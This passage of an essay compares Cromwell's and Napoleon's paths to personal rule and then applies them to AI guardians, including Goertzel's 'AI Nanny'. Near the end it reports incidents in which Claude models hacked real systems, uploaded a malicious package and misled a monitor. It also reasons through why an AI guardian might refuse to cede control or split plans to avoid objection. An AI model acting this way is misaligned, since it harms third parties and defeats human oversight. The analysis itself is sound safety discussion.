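Hereditary rule has a much better record in older monarchies. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) studied 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture, where the eldest son inherits, with election, usually by a small elite, and agnatic seniority, where the ruler's brothers come before his sons. They counted a monarch as deposed if opponents at home murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

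| | Primogeniture | Election | Brothers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Kokkonen and Sundell argue that primogeniture does more than make the successor known. It also eases the crown-prince problem, because an eldest son is usually young enough to wait for the throne, while a brother close to the king's age may never rule unless he seizes it. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. That figure probably exaggerates the effect, since a rival who overthrows a king seldom passes the crown to the king's son.

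The difference between the rules could also reflect when and where each was common. In a model that allows for changes over time, a monarch under primogeniture had a 75% lower risk of deposition at any point in his reign than an elected one. After adjustments for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, his risk was 63% lower. Perhaps only strong kings could introduce primogeniture, and their strength kept them safe. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore compared each of the twelve states that changed their rules with itself at other times, and still found that the risk was about two-thirds lower under primogeniture. This removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, but a king might still have changed the law when he was unusually strong.

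Their later work on civil war, quoted in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020), covers 28 states. It uses monarchs' natural deaths to estimate the effect of succession, because politics did not determine when those deaths occurred. It found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war and that primogeniture reduced that risk.

These results are less reassuring for the founder of a dynasty. Kokkonen and Sundell reasonably wanted to study laws that states really applied, so they counted a succession law only if an heir had taken the throne under it and survived his first year. Napoleon II would have failed this test, and so would Richard Cromwell, even if England had had a hereditary law. In a hypothetical case where 100 new rulers adopt primogeniture and 40 of their families lose power at the first succession, the study would leave those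 40 out of the primogeniture group, and the rule would look safe because the other 60 had done well. A founder deciding whether to adopt it would still face a 40% chance of failure.

In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, states that used primogeniture also lost more monarchs to outside attack than other states did. Kokkonen and Sundell estimate that this disadvantage took 200 to 300 years to become an advantage. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* notes that election and brother succession had produced adults who were readier for battle. Napoleon left his throne to a child while he was at war with most of Europe.

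### The sons of modern dictators

The rulers in Brownlee's *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2007) are closer to Cromwell and Napoleon, since none of them was a king. Among 258 autocrats who ruled for at least three years after the Second World War, Brownlee identified 22 cases in which a son might have succeeded. In seven of them, the ruler had come to power before his party existed. Five of these rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the other fifteen cases, the party existed before the ruler took power, and only three sons succeeded.

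Brownlee builds on the economist Gordon Tullock's argument that members of a regime accept the ruler's son because they fear a struggle among themselves. An established party has its own way of choosing leaders, so its members need the son less.

The English council of September 1658 behaved much as Tullock would predict, but the army resembled Brownlee's older parties. It had existed for eight years before there was a Protector, and its officers had their own council and were used to deciding who should govern. France fits less well. Napoleon had largely created the institutions around him, which should have favoured his son, but unlike Brownlee's cases, his rule ended with enemy troops in the capital.

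Taking office is also easier than keeping it. Ramfis Trujillo, one of the sons Brownlee discusses, took control of the Dominican Republic after assassins killed his father in May 1961, but was in exile before the end of the year.

### Why victories are hard to inherit

A new dynasty has no habit of obedience to rely on, so its officials have more reason to wait before backing an heir. Suppose an official who backs the heir gains 10 if the heir survives and loses 30 if the heir falls, while an official who waits gains and loses nothing. He should back the heir only if he thinks the chance of survival is above 75%. In an old monarchy he might put it at 95% and declare for the heir. In a new one he might put it at 60% and wait, even if he likes the heir, and if enough officials do the same, the heir falls.

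Old dynasties could survive even a child on the throne. Louis XIV became king at four and Louis XV at five. Serious revolts broke out during Louis XIV's minority, but the rebels claimed to be fighting the king's ministers and did not dispute his right to be king. Charles II lost his last battle in England in 1651 and spent nearly nine years abroad, yet royalists still agreed that he should be king.

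Oliver Cromwell and Napoleon based their claim to obedience on their victories. The German sociologist Max Weber called this kind of personal authority charismatic. Their sons could inherit the office and the income, but not their fathers' record of victories or the soldiers' memories of serving under them. A founder can also lose his reputation for winning in his own lifetime. The Austrian emperor kept his throne when Napoleon occupied Vienna in 1805 and again in 1809, but Napoleon had to abdicate after losing Paris once. According to Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, Napoleon had said in 1813 that rulers born to a throne could lose twenty battles and go home, but that he could not.

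Hereditary succession might have worked better if Cromwell and Napoleon had ruled for longer. Among European monarchs, the heirs of long-reigning rulers lost their thrones less often, and the length of the previous reign mattered at least as much as the rule of succession. Oliver had been Protector for less than five years when he died, and Napoleon had been emperor for not quite ten when he first abdicated. Reece thinks Richard would have been an admirable ruler of a settled country with an established regime, but Oliver had needed him to establish one.

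The Bonapartes eventually returned to power. Napoleon's nephew Louis-Napoleon won a presidential election in December 1848, seized power in a coup three years later and became emperor in 1852. He called himself Napoleon III, counting his cousin, Napoleon's son, as a former emperor. The family name had helped him greatly with voters, but he took the throne himself rather than inheriting it.

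## Rival explanations of the turn to personal rule

Cromwell and Napoleon started as servants of an assembly, and historians still disagree about why they ended as rulers for life. The main explanations are personal ambition, a balance between social classes, charisma, the interests of the men around the ruler, and a war that never quite ended. All of them rest on the assumption that the army had bargaining power, since neither man could have kept office without it. A useful explanation should also predict some feature of the two careers that could have been different.

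### Ambition

Edward Hyde, the royalist adviser who later became Earl of Clarendon, thought Cromwell had planned his rise. Graham, in *To what extent were Oliver Cromwell’s actions Machiavellian?*, quotes him calling Cromwell "the greatest dissembler living", whose every act, however imprudent it looked, was "necessary to the design". Nothing Cromwell did could count against this theory, because even a refusal of power could be explained as pretence.

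The most direct evidence of early ambition is a question that Cromwell reportedly put to Bulstrode Whitelocke in 1652, "what if a man should take upon him to be king?" But Whitelocke wrote up the conversation after the monarchy had returned, when he had good reason to show that he had argued against the idea. The French cardinal de Retz passed on a second-hand remark that suggests the opposite, in which Cromwell said that a man never climbs so high as when he does not know where he is going.

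Cromwell's refusal of the crown is weaker evidence of what he wanted than it seems. Suppose an observer in early 1657 thinks there is a 50% chance that Cromwell wants to be king. With his officers threatening to desert him, even a man who wanted the crown might have an 80% chance of refusing it, while a man who did not want it might have a 95% chance. On these invented numbers, the refusal should lower the observer's estimate that Cromwell wanted the crown only from 50% to about 46%. Napoleon's objections to hereditary rule in 1800 are weak evidence for the same reason, because agreeing with Lucien in public would have alarmed the republicans he still needed.

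Graham compares Cromwell's conduct with the advice in Machiavelli's *The Prince* and finds many matches, such as keeping the soldiers content at the politicians' expense. But he concludes that Cromwell differed from Machiavelli's prince because his aims were religious. This is probably right about Cromwell's motives, but the difference matters less for the constitution, because a general who believes that God has work for him has at least as much reason to stay in office as one who simply enjoys ruling.

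Cromwell's admirers thought that power had improved him. "The cup which has intoxicated almost all others sobered him," wrote Macaulay in an 1828 essay that compared him with Napoleon. Macaulay cited Cromwell's conduct as evidence. A selfish general, he thought, would have started large wars on the Continent and led the armies himself, whereas Cromwell built up the navy, which was useless for coercing Englishmen and whose victories added nothing to his own fame. But Cromwell chose to fight Spain, and in 1657 he sent troops to Flanders. Macaulay also praised the soldiers for submitting to the civil power, although they had purged Parliament in 1648 and expelled it in 1653.

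There is more evidence about Napoleon, but it conflicts. According to The New York Review of Books, in 1792 he hired bandits to kidnap an election commissioner who seemed to favour a rival for command of the volunteers of Ajaccio in Corsica. In exile on St Helena, he dated his larger ambitions to the victory at Lodi in May 1796. Yet in 1804 he had told Roederer that any ambition he had was as natural to him as the blood in his veins. These three accounts are compatible if he developed a taste for winning by force early and his aims grew as each success made another possible. One evolutionary theory holds that power itself corrupts people, but that is a separate question.

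Ambition cannot explain why so few ambitious men became rulers. Augereau's troops occupied the French chambers in 1797, and he hoped for a seat on the Directory, but he got a command in Germany instead. Lambert wrote himself a strong position in the Instrument of Government and lost it four years later. Jourdan (2015), reviewing a biography of the young Bonaparte, asks what period, apart from the Italian Renaissance, could have been more favourable to a young soldier from the gentry. Before 1789 the higher ranks of the army had required proof of noble ancestry, and the throne belonged to one family. The Revolution greatly increased what an ambitious French officer could hope to get, though it did not make officers more ambitious.

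### A balance between classes

The best-known theory of rule by a Bonaparte is about Napoleon's nephew rather than Napoleon himself. Marx wrote *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* in 1852 to explain how the nephew had overthrown the French parliament the previous December. He argued that the propertied middle class, or bourgeoisie, had crushed the workers of Paris and then grown so afraid of disorder that it gave up its own parliament. Power passed to an executive with half a million officials and another half a million soldiers.

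Marx thought this executive rested on the peasants who owned small plots, the largest class in France. Each family lived off its own land and had little contact with the others, so the peasants could not organise to defend their interests. "They cannot represent themselves, they must be represented," he wrote, and their representative had to be a master strong enough to protect them from the other classes.

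Marx explained the first Napoleon's rule differently from that of his nephew, Louis Bonaparte. The Revolution had just freed the peasants' land from feudal dues, and Napoleon confirmed their ownership. His soldiers were peasants defending what they had recently gained, and the new markets and plunder won by conquest on the Continent brought them more than they had paid in taxes. In Marx's view, the state under the first Napoleon prepared the way for bourgeois rule, and it seemed to become independent of every class only under the nephew.

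Later Marxists turned this into a general theory. Engels, in *The Origin of the Family, Private Property and the State*, argued that the state normally serves the strongest class but gains some independence when two warring classes are nearly equal. He applied this to the absolute monarchs of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and to both Napoleons, who in his account played workers and bourgeoisie off against each other. This is a poor description of France in 1799, which had few factory workers and whose government had already put down the uprisings of the Paris poor in 1795.

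In writings collected in *A Gramsci Reader*, the Italian communist Gramsci extended the theory to England by listing Cromwell with Julius Caesar and both Napoleons. He used "Caesarism" for situations in which two forces are so evenly matched that continuing the fight would destroy both, and a great personality steps in to arbitrate. He called it progressive if it helped the newer force to win, as under Napoleon I, and regressive if it helped the older one, as under Napoleon III. He thought Napoleon I succeeded partly because the two sides were capable of merging. The return of the émigrés in 1802 and the careers that many nobles made under the Empire support this view. Gramsci did not work out which two forces had been balanced in Cromwell's England.

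The theory is strongest on property. During the Revolution the state had seized land from the Church and the émigrés and sold it to several hundred thousand buyers, who would have been in danger if the Bourbons returned. The constitution of 1799 guaranteed their purchases, the Pope promised in the Concordat not to disturb them, and Napoleon declared the sales irreversible in his 1804 oath as Emperor. Trotsky's *The Workers’ State, Thermidor and Bonapartism* (1935) describes him as the guardian of the new property against both the poor and the former owners.

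England had similar buyers. Parliament had sold the lands of the Crown and the bishops, often to officers, and the Instrument of Government confirmed the sales. But the buyers did not agree about who should govern. Haselrig, who had bought much of the bishop of Durham's estate, opposed the Protectorate from the start. Lambert, who owned a former royal manor at Wimbledon, helped create the Protectorate but opposed making Cromwell king. Both men needed to keep the Stuarts out, but that did not commit either of them to Cromwell.

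The theory also fits the Directory, which was headed by five men who could outvote one another, not by a single ruler. The Directory overturned a royalist election victory in 1797, then in May 1798 removed about a hundred newly elected deputies, most of them from the left, so it was holding a balance between two hostile sides. Gramsci allowed for such cases by writing that Caesarism can exist without a Caesar and that every coalition government is a first stage of it. If so, a balance between classes can explain why a government rises above the parties, but not why one man should head it for life.

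### Charisma

Weber's theory of authority was more concerned with why people obey one particular man. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* distinguishes three grounds on which people accept a ruler's commands as legitimate. Under legal authority, they obey a set of rules, and an official can command only what the rules allow. Under traditional authority, they obey a person whose position rests on long-standing custom. Under charismatic authority, they obey someone because they believe he has exceptional powers or qualities, whether or not he really has them.

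Weber concluded that while losing wars endangers a monarchy, winning them may endanger a republic, because a victorious general can then claim authority of his own. This fits both Cromwell and Napoleon.

The soldiers' attachment to Cromwell and Napoleon is well attested, but how far it spread beyond the army is less certain. Napoleon's first plebiscite drew fewer genuine votes than the Jacobin one of 1793, and at Saint-Cloud the guards acted only when Lucien, the lawful president of the chamber they guarded, called on them. In Weber's terms, the coup succeeded through legal authority after charisma had failed. Napoleon's popularity grew once he was in office, so it explains the life consulate of 1802 better than it explains his seizure of power.

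Charisma belongs to one person, and a ruler who wants to leave it to somebody else must attach it to something that lasts. Weber named two ways to do this. People may believe that charisma runs in a family (hereditary charisma) or that it belongs to a position, whoever holds it (charisma of office). Napoleon used the law of succession to establish hereditary charisma and the Pope's presence at his coronation in December 1804 to establish charisma of office. The lawyers of 1657, by contrast, hoped that making Cromwell king would move him from charismatic authority to the traditional kind, whose limits they knew.

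Weber also remarked that in Napoleon's case a strict bureaucracy grew directly out of a charismatic movement. The bureaucracy helped Napoleon's family less than they might have expected, because officials who obey anyone with the right papers will also obey a usurper who forges them, as some obeyed Malet in 1812.

Weber also observed that as long as the people through whom a ruler governs depend on him, he is stronger than any one of them but weaker than all of them together. Cromwell's relations with his officers in 1657 closely fit this pattern. In May he turned down the crown when they opposed it as a group, and in July he dismissed Lambert, who had no one supporting him.

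David Bell's *Men on Horseback* (2020) argues that charismatic authoritarianism is as modern as liberal democracy and has many of the same origins. His examples include Napoleon, Toussaint Louverture of Saint-Domingue and Simón Bolívar. Bunk's *Democracy's Demagogues* quotes Bell's observation that democracies are especially suspicious of charismatic leaders, but that the longing for them took on new importance just as modern democracy was beginning. Such leaders helped break up the old order and gave the public a personal tie to the new one. Writers of the time also portrayed them meeting ordinary people on familiar terms, which admirers of old-style kings had never done in their portrayals.

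Bell's account of charismatic authority describes Napoleon's newspapers and plebiscites well. Cromwell came more than a century too early for it, and his following was of an older kind. His godly soldiers saw his victories as evidence of God's favour, which is close to what "charisma" meant in early Christianity. Bell may have explained the form Napoleon's authority took, but Cromwell's career suggests that a general did not need a democratic age to acquire such authority.

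### The men who needed a ruler

Napoleon's supporters had their own reasons for giving him more power. *Napoleon and His Collaborators* (Woloch, 2002) describes a gradual move towards dictatorship that began when disaffected politicians recruited a general. According to Publishers Weekly, Woloch's main contention is that these men's careers best show the nature of the regime. Napoleon disguised each new power with legal forms and the language of 1789. He kept his partners loyal by giving them political security, wealth, social status and important work, according to the publisher's description on AbeBooks.

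Security mattered most to the men who had voted to execute Louis XVI, including Fouché and Sieyès. They also feared a Jacobin revival, since many of them had helped bring down Robespierre. A calculation shows how such a man might accept a ruler he did not especially like. Suppose his present office is worth 10 to him, and making Napoleon more powerful would take away influence worth 4 but reduce the chance of a Bourbon return from 30% to 10%.

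| | Value of a Bourbon return to him | Expected value now | Expected value with a stronger ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for the king's death | −40 | −5 | +1.4 |
| Can expect a pardon | +5 | +8.5 | +5.9 |

The first man gains from a stronger Napoleon and the second loses. Napoleon's execution of the Duke of Enghien in March 1804 reassured the first man, because it made a deal between Napoleon and the Bourbons much less likely. Regicides had good reason to fear a Bourbon return. In 1816 the restored monarchy banished most of the surviving regicides who had rallied to Napoleon in 1815, including Fouché and Sieyès. But not every regicide supported Napoleon's personal rule. Carnot, who had also voted for the king's death, opposed both the life consulate and the Empire.

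In England the pattern was almost the reverse. Bradshaw had presided over the king's trial and Ludlow had signed the death warrant, so both had good reason to fear Charles II, yet they rejected Cromwell's rule. The keenest supporters of a Cromwellian crown were civilians such as Broghill, Wolseley and Downing, who had not signed the warrant. They seem to have wanted a settled government under law, with the generals out of politics, and after 1660 they accepted that a Stuart king could provide it. Charles II made Broghill an earl. Downing, by then the king's envoy to the Dutch, tracked down three regicides and sent them back to England to be executed.

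The collaborators' interests therefore explain more in France than in England. They also explain why Napoleon's supporters deserted him so quickly. The Senate's draft constitution of April 1814 invited the Bourbons back and let existing senators keep their seats and endowments. Many of the men who had made Napoleon emperor no longer needed him once the Bourbons seemed to offer security.

These interests cannot explain why the politicians had so few generals to choose from. Sieyès wanted one who would leave when the work was done, but he settled for Napoleon because Joubert was dead and Moreau was unwilling.

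### A war that never ended

If a state hands power to a soldier because it is in danger, it can reasonably expect him to give the power back when the danger has passed. On this account, Cromwell and Napoleon stayed because it never did. The theory predicts that their powers grew in wartime, and most of the steps did fall in wartime:

| Step | State of the war |
|---|---|
| Expulsion of the Rump, April 1653 | Naval war with the Dutch |
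| Protectorate, December 1653 | The same war, which ended in April 1654 |
| Humble Petition and Advice, 1657 | War with Spain, which Cromwell had begun |
| Brumaire coup, November 1799 | War with Austria and Britain |
| Consulate for life, August 1802 | Peace in Europe |
| Empire, May 1804 | War with Britain |

Five of the six steps came in wartime, but about four would have done so if the steps had fallen at random. Between the first step and the last, England was at war for roughly two-thirds of the time and France for about three-quarters.

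The exception also matters more than the other five because Napoleon received his office for life as a reward for making peace. Danger had been an argument for appointing him, and victory then became a reason to keep him.

The end of a war leads to a return of power only if someone other than the army can decide that the work is done and enforce that decision. In 1647, the New Model Army had won the war it was created to fight, but it refused when Parliament ordered it to disband. Neither the Instrument of Government nor the constitution of 1799 tied the ruler's **remit**, the task and powers that a state gives its guardian, to the end of a war.

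A ruler can also prolong the danger that seems to justify his rule. In *Napoleon the Double*, a review of Steven Englund's life of Napoleon, Sarfatti reports that Englund dates the Emperor's decline from the breakdown of the peace of Amiens and blames Napoleon chiefly, though not solely, for it. Cromwell likewise chose to attack the Spanish West Indies. Both men helped cause the wars that seemed to make them indispensable, so the unfinished war was a result of personal rule as well as a cause. Still, even a peaceful First Consul would have faced hostile European kings who regarded his government as illegitimate.

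### Two checks from the same period

The Dutch Republic gave one family hereditary power in 1747 without a conquering general. The stadtholder, an official who commanded the troops and had a large say in appointments, was by custom a prince of Orange. Most of the provinces had left the post vacant since 1702. When a French army crossed the border in April 1747, crowds demanded a prince, and within weeks all seven provinces had accepted William IV. By the end of the year they had made his office hereditary in both the male and the female line. France made peace in 1748, but the office stayed hereditary. When William died in 1751, his three-year-old son succeeded him under a regency and remained stadtholder until the French invaded again in 1795.

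William had won no battles and had no army to threaten the provinces with, so neither personal victories nor military bargaining power explains his rise. A foreign invasion and his family's reputation were enough. The Dutch case is good evidence that even an emergency that lasts little more than a year can produce a permanent office. It also supports Weber on hereditary charisma. The house of Orange had led the Dutch for generations, and its infant heir inherited a people used to obeying his family, which Napoleon's son never had.

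In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, later Haiti, Toussaint Louverture, a former slave, rose through the slave revolt that began in 1791. By early 1801 he had driven out the British, defeated his main rival and occupied the Spanish half of the island. An assembly he had arranged, made up largely of white and mixed-race property owners, then wrote a constitution. It abolished slavery forever and appointed him governor for life, a year before Napoleon became consul for life.

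Toussaint alone received a life term, as a reward for his services, while later governors were to serve for five years at a time. Only he could choose his successor, whose name would stay in a sealed packet until Toussaint died, but the office was not made hereditary. These provisions put charismatic authority into law almost exactly as Weber describes it, since the privilege was personal to Toussaint and was to lapse with him.

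Each of the other explanations fits Toussaint too, so his case is of little help in choosing between them. He was ambitious, he stood between the planters and the people they had enslaved, and the planters who helped to write his constitution needed his troops to keep the plantations working. He also faced a real danger from France. Napoleon's army landed in early 1802, seized him that June and shipped him to France, where he died in prison.

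George Washington is the standard counterexample because he resigned his command in 1783 while leading a victorious army that was owed pay. According to Enfilade (2021), Napoleon praised Washington while creating an entirely different form of leadership.

### Which explanations compete

Several of these explanations can be true together because they apply to different stages. Ambition and the army's strength apply mainly to the seizure of power. The collaborators' interests explain why Napoleon's powers grew afterwards, and charisma helps to explain why the sons could not inherit their fathers' authority.

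Charisma and the collaborator theory are rival explanations of whose support kept the ruler in office. If he relied mainly on the devotion of soldiers and the public, the prominent men around him should have been the last to dare to desert, whereas they should have left first if his position rested on their calculations. In April 1814 Napoleon's marshals refused to march on Paris and his senators deposed him, while much of the rank and file was still willing to fight. When he returned from exile the following March, the troops sent to stop him joined him. The collaborator theory thus fits the conduct of the prominent men and charisma fits that of the soldiers, but by 1814 Napoleon needed the prominent men more to stay in power.

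The ambition theory has two competing versions, that each man planned his rise from the beginning or that he discovered his aims along the way. The second is more likely for both Cromwell and Napoleon, because nobody in 1645 could have foreseen the office of Lord Protector, and Napoleon's plans in 1799 depended on which politicians approached him. The class and collaborator theories both involve property, but the class theory has difficulty explaining why buyers of confiscated land such as Haselrig and Lambert opposed Cromwell, who was supposedly protecting them.

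### What two cases cannot prove

Historians compare Cromwell and Napoleon because both became rulers, so the pair is a poor sample for explaining why some generals take power. Suppose that 20 victorious generals had served revolutions, that all 20 were equally ambitious, and that two took power. A historian who studied only those two would find ambition in both and might think it decisive, although the other 18 were just as ambitious and did not take power. Two cases also cannot show how often such generals become rulers. Even if the two had been chosen at random, and only 30% of such generals took power, there would be about a 9% chance that both had done so.

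The explanations also outnumber the cases. Five causes that may each be present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and Cromwell and Napoleon cover at most two of those combinations. Adding the Dutch and Saint-Domingue cases raises the maximum to four, but the four cases are not fully independent, because Napoleon's contemporaries had studied Cromwell and Toussaint was an officer of the French Republic.

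Two cases are better at refuting general claims than at proving them. Napoleon's life consulate shows that a ruler can gain permanent power in peacetime, and Cromwell's career shows that personal rule does not require a crown. The order of events within each case can also support one cause over another, as when Cromwell refused the crown on the day his officers' petition arrived.

Russian revolutionaries who tried to apply the French precedent to their own country found that such comparisons are easy to get wrong. In the 1920s Stalin's opponents split over whether the Soviet Union had gone through its "Thermidor", named after the month in which Robespierre fell. Trotsky (1931) warned that historical analogies mislead people who handle them badly. Four years later he admitted that his own side had misused this one by treating Thermidor as the start of a counterrevolution, when the original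 had only moved power from one group of revolutionaries to another. He now dated the Soviet Thermidor to 1924, so it had already happened when he and his allies were denying it.

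## What the cases show about AI entrusted with defense

A state that relied on AI for its defence would be creating a new kind of armed guardian. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed one for the whole world. He expected advancing technology to let small groups do enormous damage, and he thought nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably stay benevolent. He suggested first building a more modest AI to keep the planet safe while researchers worked on that problem. He called it an "AI Nanny" because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

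The AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its programmed goals would include the following:

- not to change those goals, and not to increase its own intelligence quickly
- to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- to block any new technology that could stop it from achieving its other goals
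- not to do anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance
- to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it might be misinterpreting its goals

The 200-year limit is an odd hand-back clause, because the AI Nanny would pass control to another machine instead of returning it to people. Goertzel does not mention Cromwell or Napoleon, so the parallels with them are inferences from the two histories.

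### Can a protector prepare its own replacement?

Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, put the proposal to readers of the forum LessWrong. One of them, who signs as jimrandomh, could not see how to reconcile the handover with the ban on threatening technology. The difficulty can be set out in steps:

1. The AI Nanny must stop any technology that threatens its ability to do its job.
2. Its successor must be more intelligent than it is.
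3. A more intelligent AI could probably overpower it, so the successor is itself a threatening technology.
4. Preparing the successor would take research and prototypes, which the AI Nanny would have to stop.

An AI Nanny that applied the ban strictly would therefore reach the end of its term with nothing to hand power to.

Carl Shulman suggested in reply that the ban probably covered only unauthorised or unsupervised research. This removes the contradiction, but someone must then authorise the research. If the AI Nanny does, it controls what may replace it, much as Napoleon did after he gained the right in 1802 to present his own successor. If humans do, the AI Nanny must allow projects that it considers dangerous.

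Even a perfectly honest AI Nanny might withhold permission to build its successor for too long. Suppose each year of work on a successor carries a 1% chance that an unfinished version escapes control. Thirty years would then carry a 26% risk. If the AI Nanny accepts at most a 5% total risk, it can allow only five years of work, so a successor that takes thirty years to build could never be finished.

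Goertzel considered what should happen if the 200 years ran out before anyone had solved the problem. He wrote that one obvious possibility was to relaunch the AI Nanny for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control that humans or the AI Nanny might devise. Napoleon's ten-year term was also renewable, and the Senate offered to extend it before the end of its third year.

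Another reader, Richard Kennaway, called this a standard failing of politics: the right time to repeal a temporary measure tends never to arrive. His example was the British income tax, which Sir Robert Peel introduced in 1842 as a temporary measure. It still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time. The example is less gloomy than Kennaway intended, because Parliament is separate from the tax collectors and could let the tax lapse. After two centuries of an AI Nanny, there might be no comparable body that could refuse to renew its powers.

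Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had a more basic objection, according to LessWrong's entry on the idea. They thought that making an AI Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building the benevolent superintelligence that it was supposed to give people time to build. Goertzel expected the AI Nanny to be much easier, because its goals would not have to survive radical changes to its own design. That is an advantage, but the AI Nanny would still need the right goals from the start, since its designers could not easily correct it afterwards. Goertzel imagined someone discovering a fatal flaw soon after the launch, but he wrote only "Oops" and offered no way to fix it.

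### Does power corrupt only humans?

Goertzel also addressed the objection that an AI Nanny might decide to become a dictator. He argued that "power corrupts" describes human psychology and is not a general law of intelligent systems. He saw no reason why an AI designed to pursue certain goals would replace them with selfish ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had given an evolutionary argument for the same view in 2008. Among our ancestors, those who won power and used it to benefit themselves and their children left more descendants, so humans evolved to enjoy power and exploit it, even without planning to. A young revolutionary can sincerely believe that the old rulers are corrupt and that everyone would be better off with him in charge. He discovers how pleasant power is only after he wins, and by then keeping it seems right to him. Yudkowsky cited the Communist revolutionaries,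 most of whom he thought had really wanted to help the workers, and George Washington, who resisted the temptation.

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argues that human brains are "corrupted hardware", so a person's feeling that it would be right to seize power is poor evidence that it would be. He concludes that people need a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe.

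Cromwell fits this account well. He seems to have sincerely believed that necessity had forced him to act, and he wanted to judge that necessity himself, which Yudkowsky's rule forbids. Napoleon fits less well. If the story of the kidnapped election commissioner is true, he was already cheating to get a command at twenty-two, long before he had enough power to corrupt him.

Yudkowsky does not apply the rule to AI. He regards the tendency to be corrupted by power as a biological adaptation that would not appear by itself in a well-designed AI. A society of AIs that estimated consequences accurately would not need the rule. But a badly designed AI that estimated consequences inaccurately might still decide wrongly that it ought to take control, and it would not have the rule that protects humans from the same mistake.

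Goertzel also rejected Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any AI would seek resources and power. He thought the argument applied mainly to AIs competing with others of similar strength, and the AI Nanny would have no equals. But an AI that has to prevent disasters needs its robots and sensors whether or not it has rivals. Goertzel's own list of goals for the AI Nanny also includes blocking anything that might stop it from doing its job, so protecting itself is already one of its tasks.

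### Models that went beyond their task

An assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 provides some evidence about how AI systems behave when their task conflicts with their limits. It covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve a secret piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

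In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic found that the models were reckless, because they kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm, and that their reasoning was biased. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. But when researchers showed the same results to separate copies of the model without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

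These incidents fall far short of a coup. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. One model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its surroundings as real, but it continued in most reruns.

The cases cast doubt on whether an AI would make the accurate estimates that Yudkowsky's argument requires. Mythos 5 had no ancestors who had benefited from fooling themselves, yet it interpreted the evidence in the way that let it continue. Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training. The model's reasoning also misled one type of automated monitor, which accepted that the attack was simulated and so would have missed it. Overseers are similarly vulnerable when they rely on a guardian's own account of the danger, as the Council of Ancients did in November 1799 when it voted in response to a plot that nobody had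 described.

When Anthropic recreated the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the recreated exercise really was a simulation.

The researchers also restarted Mythos 5 at chosen points in the record, changed the evidence in front of it, and found that it stopped only when it had unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet. Historians cannot rerun May 1657 without the officers' petition to see whether Cromwell would have taken the crown. Such experiments give the designers of an AI guardian an advantage over Parliament in 1645, but not a guarantee, since Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed how serious the problem was.

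### Reasons to stay that need no ambition

The histories of Cromwell and Napoleon suggest several reasons why an AI entrusted with defense might not give up control, even if it did not want power and its reasoning was unbiased.

An AI guardian's task might never end. An unfinished war helped to keep both Cromwell and Napoleon in office, and an AI protecting against future technologies would have an even vaguer task. Years without a disaster look much the same whether the danger has passed or the protection is working. Suppose the guardian begins with a 50% estimate that a lasting danger exists. If it does, it would cause a catastrophe in 2% of years without protection and in 0.1% of years with it. After fifty quiet years under protection, the guardian's estimate that the danger exists falls only to 49%. It would then calculate a 31% chance of catastrophe over the next fifty years if it stepped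 down, and about 2% if it stayed. Unless its goals give some weight to the drawbacks of staying, it will stay, and after another fifty quiet years the calculation will be nearly the same.

An AI guardian might also find nobody it trusted to take over. Cromwell worked with one assembly after another and decided that each endangered what the army had fought for. An AI could have better grounds for such a judgement, because after decades of protection people would have little practice in defending themselves. It could truthfully report that they were not ready, though its own rule would be part of the reason.

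Finally, the guardian might be the only one able to enforce the limits on its power. Goertzel puts those limits among the AI Nanny's goals. If the programming works, this is safer than the oath Cromwell took, because a man can decide to break an oath. But the AI Nanny would still have to interpret its goals, and Cromwell used interpretation to dissolve his first Parliament early, counting its five months as 28 days each. Jimrandomh pointed out that the AI Nanny's values could drift even if it never rewrote them, because the world and the definitions it used to understand the world would both change.

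The ban on actions that most people would oppose has a similar weakness. As jimrandomh also noted, people's objections depend on how an AI presents its plans. Some plans would be too complicated for people to follow, and the AI could split an objectionable plan into parts that each looked harmless. In the plebiscite of 1802, French voters similarly voted on only one part of a much larger change.

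In England and France, the unfinished task and the lack of a successor always worked alongside human motives such as pay, fear of punishment and the enjoyment of power. The two histories therefore cannot prove that either one would be enough to keep a guardian in power without those motives.

### AI as the general or AI as the army

In Goertzel's proposal, AI would take Cromwell's place as the guardian who governs. But AI could also take the place of his army, with a human still giving the orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine that possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research institute Forethought. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Yudkowsky's theory of corruption would apply fully to such people, because they have human brains.

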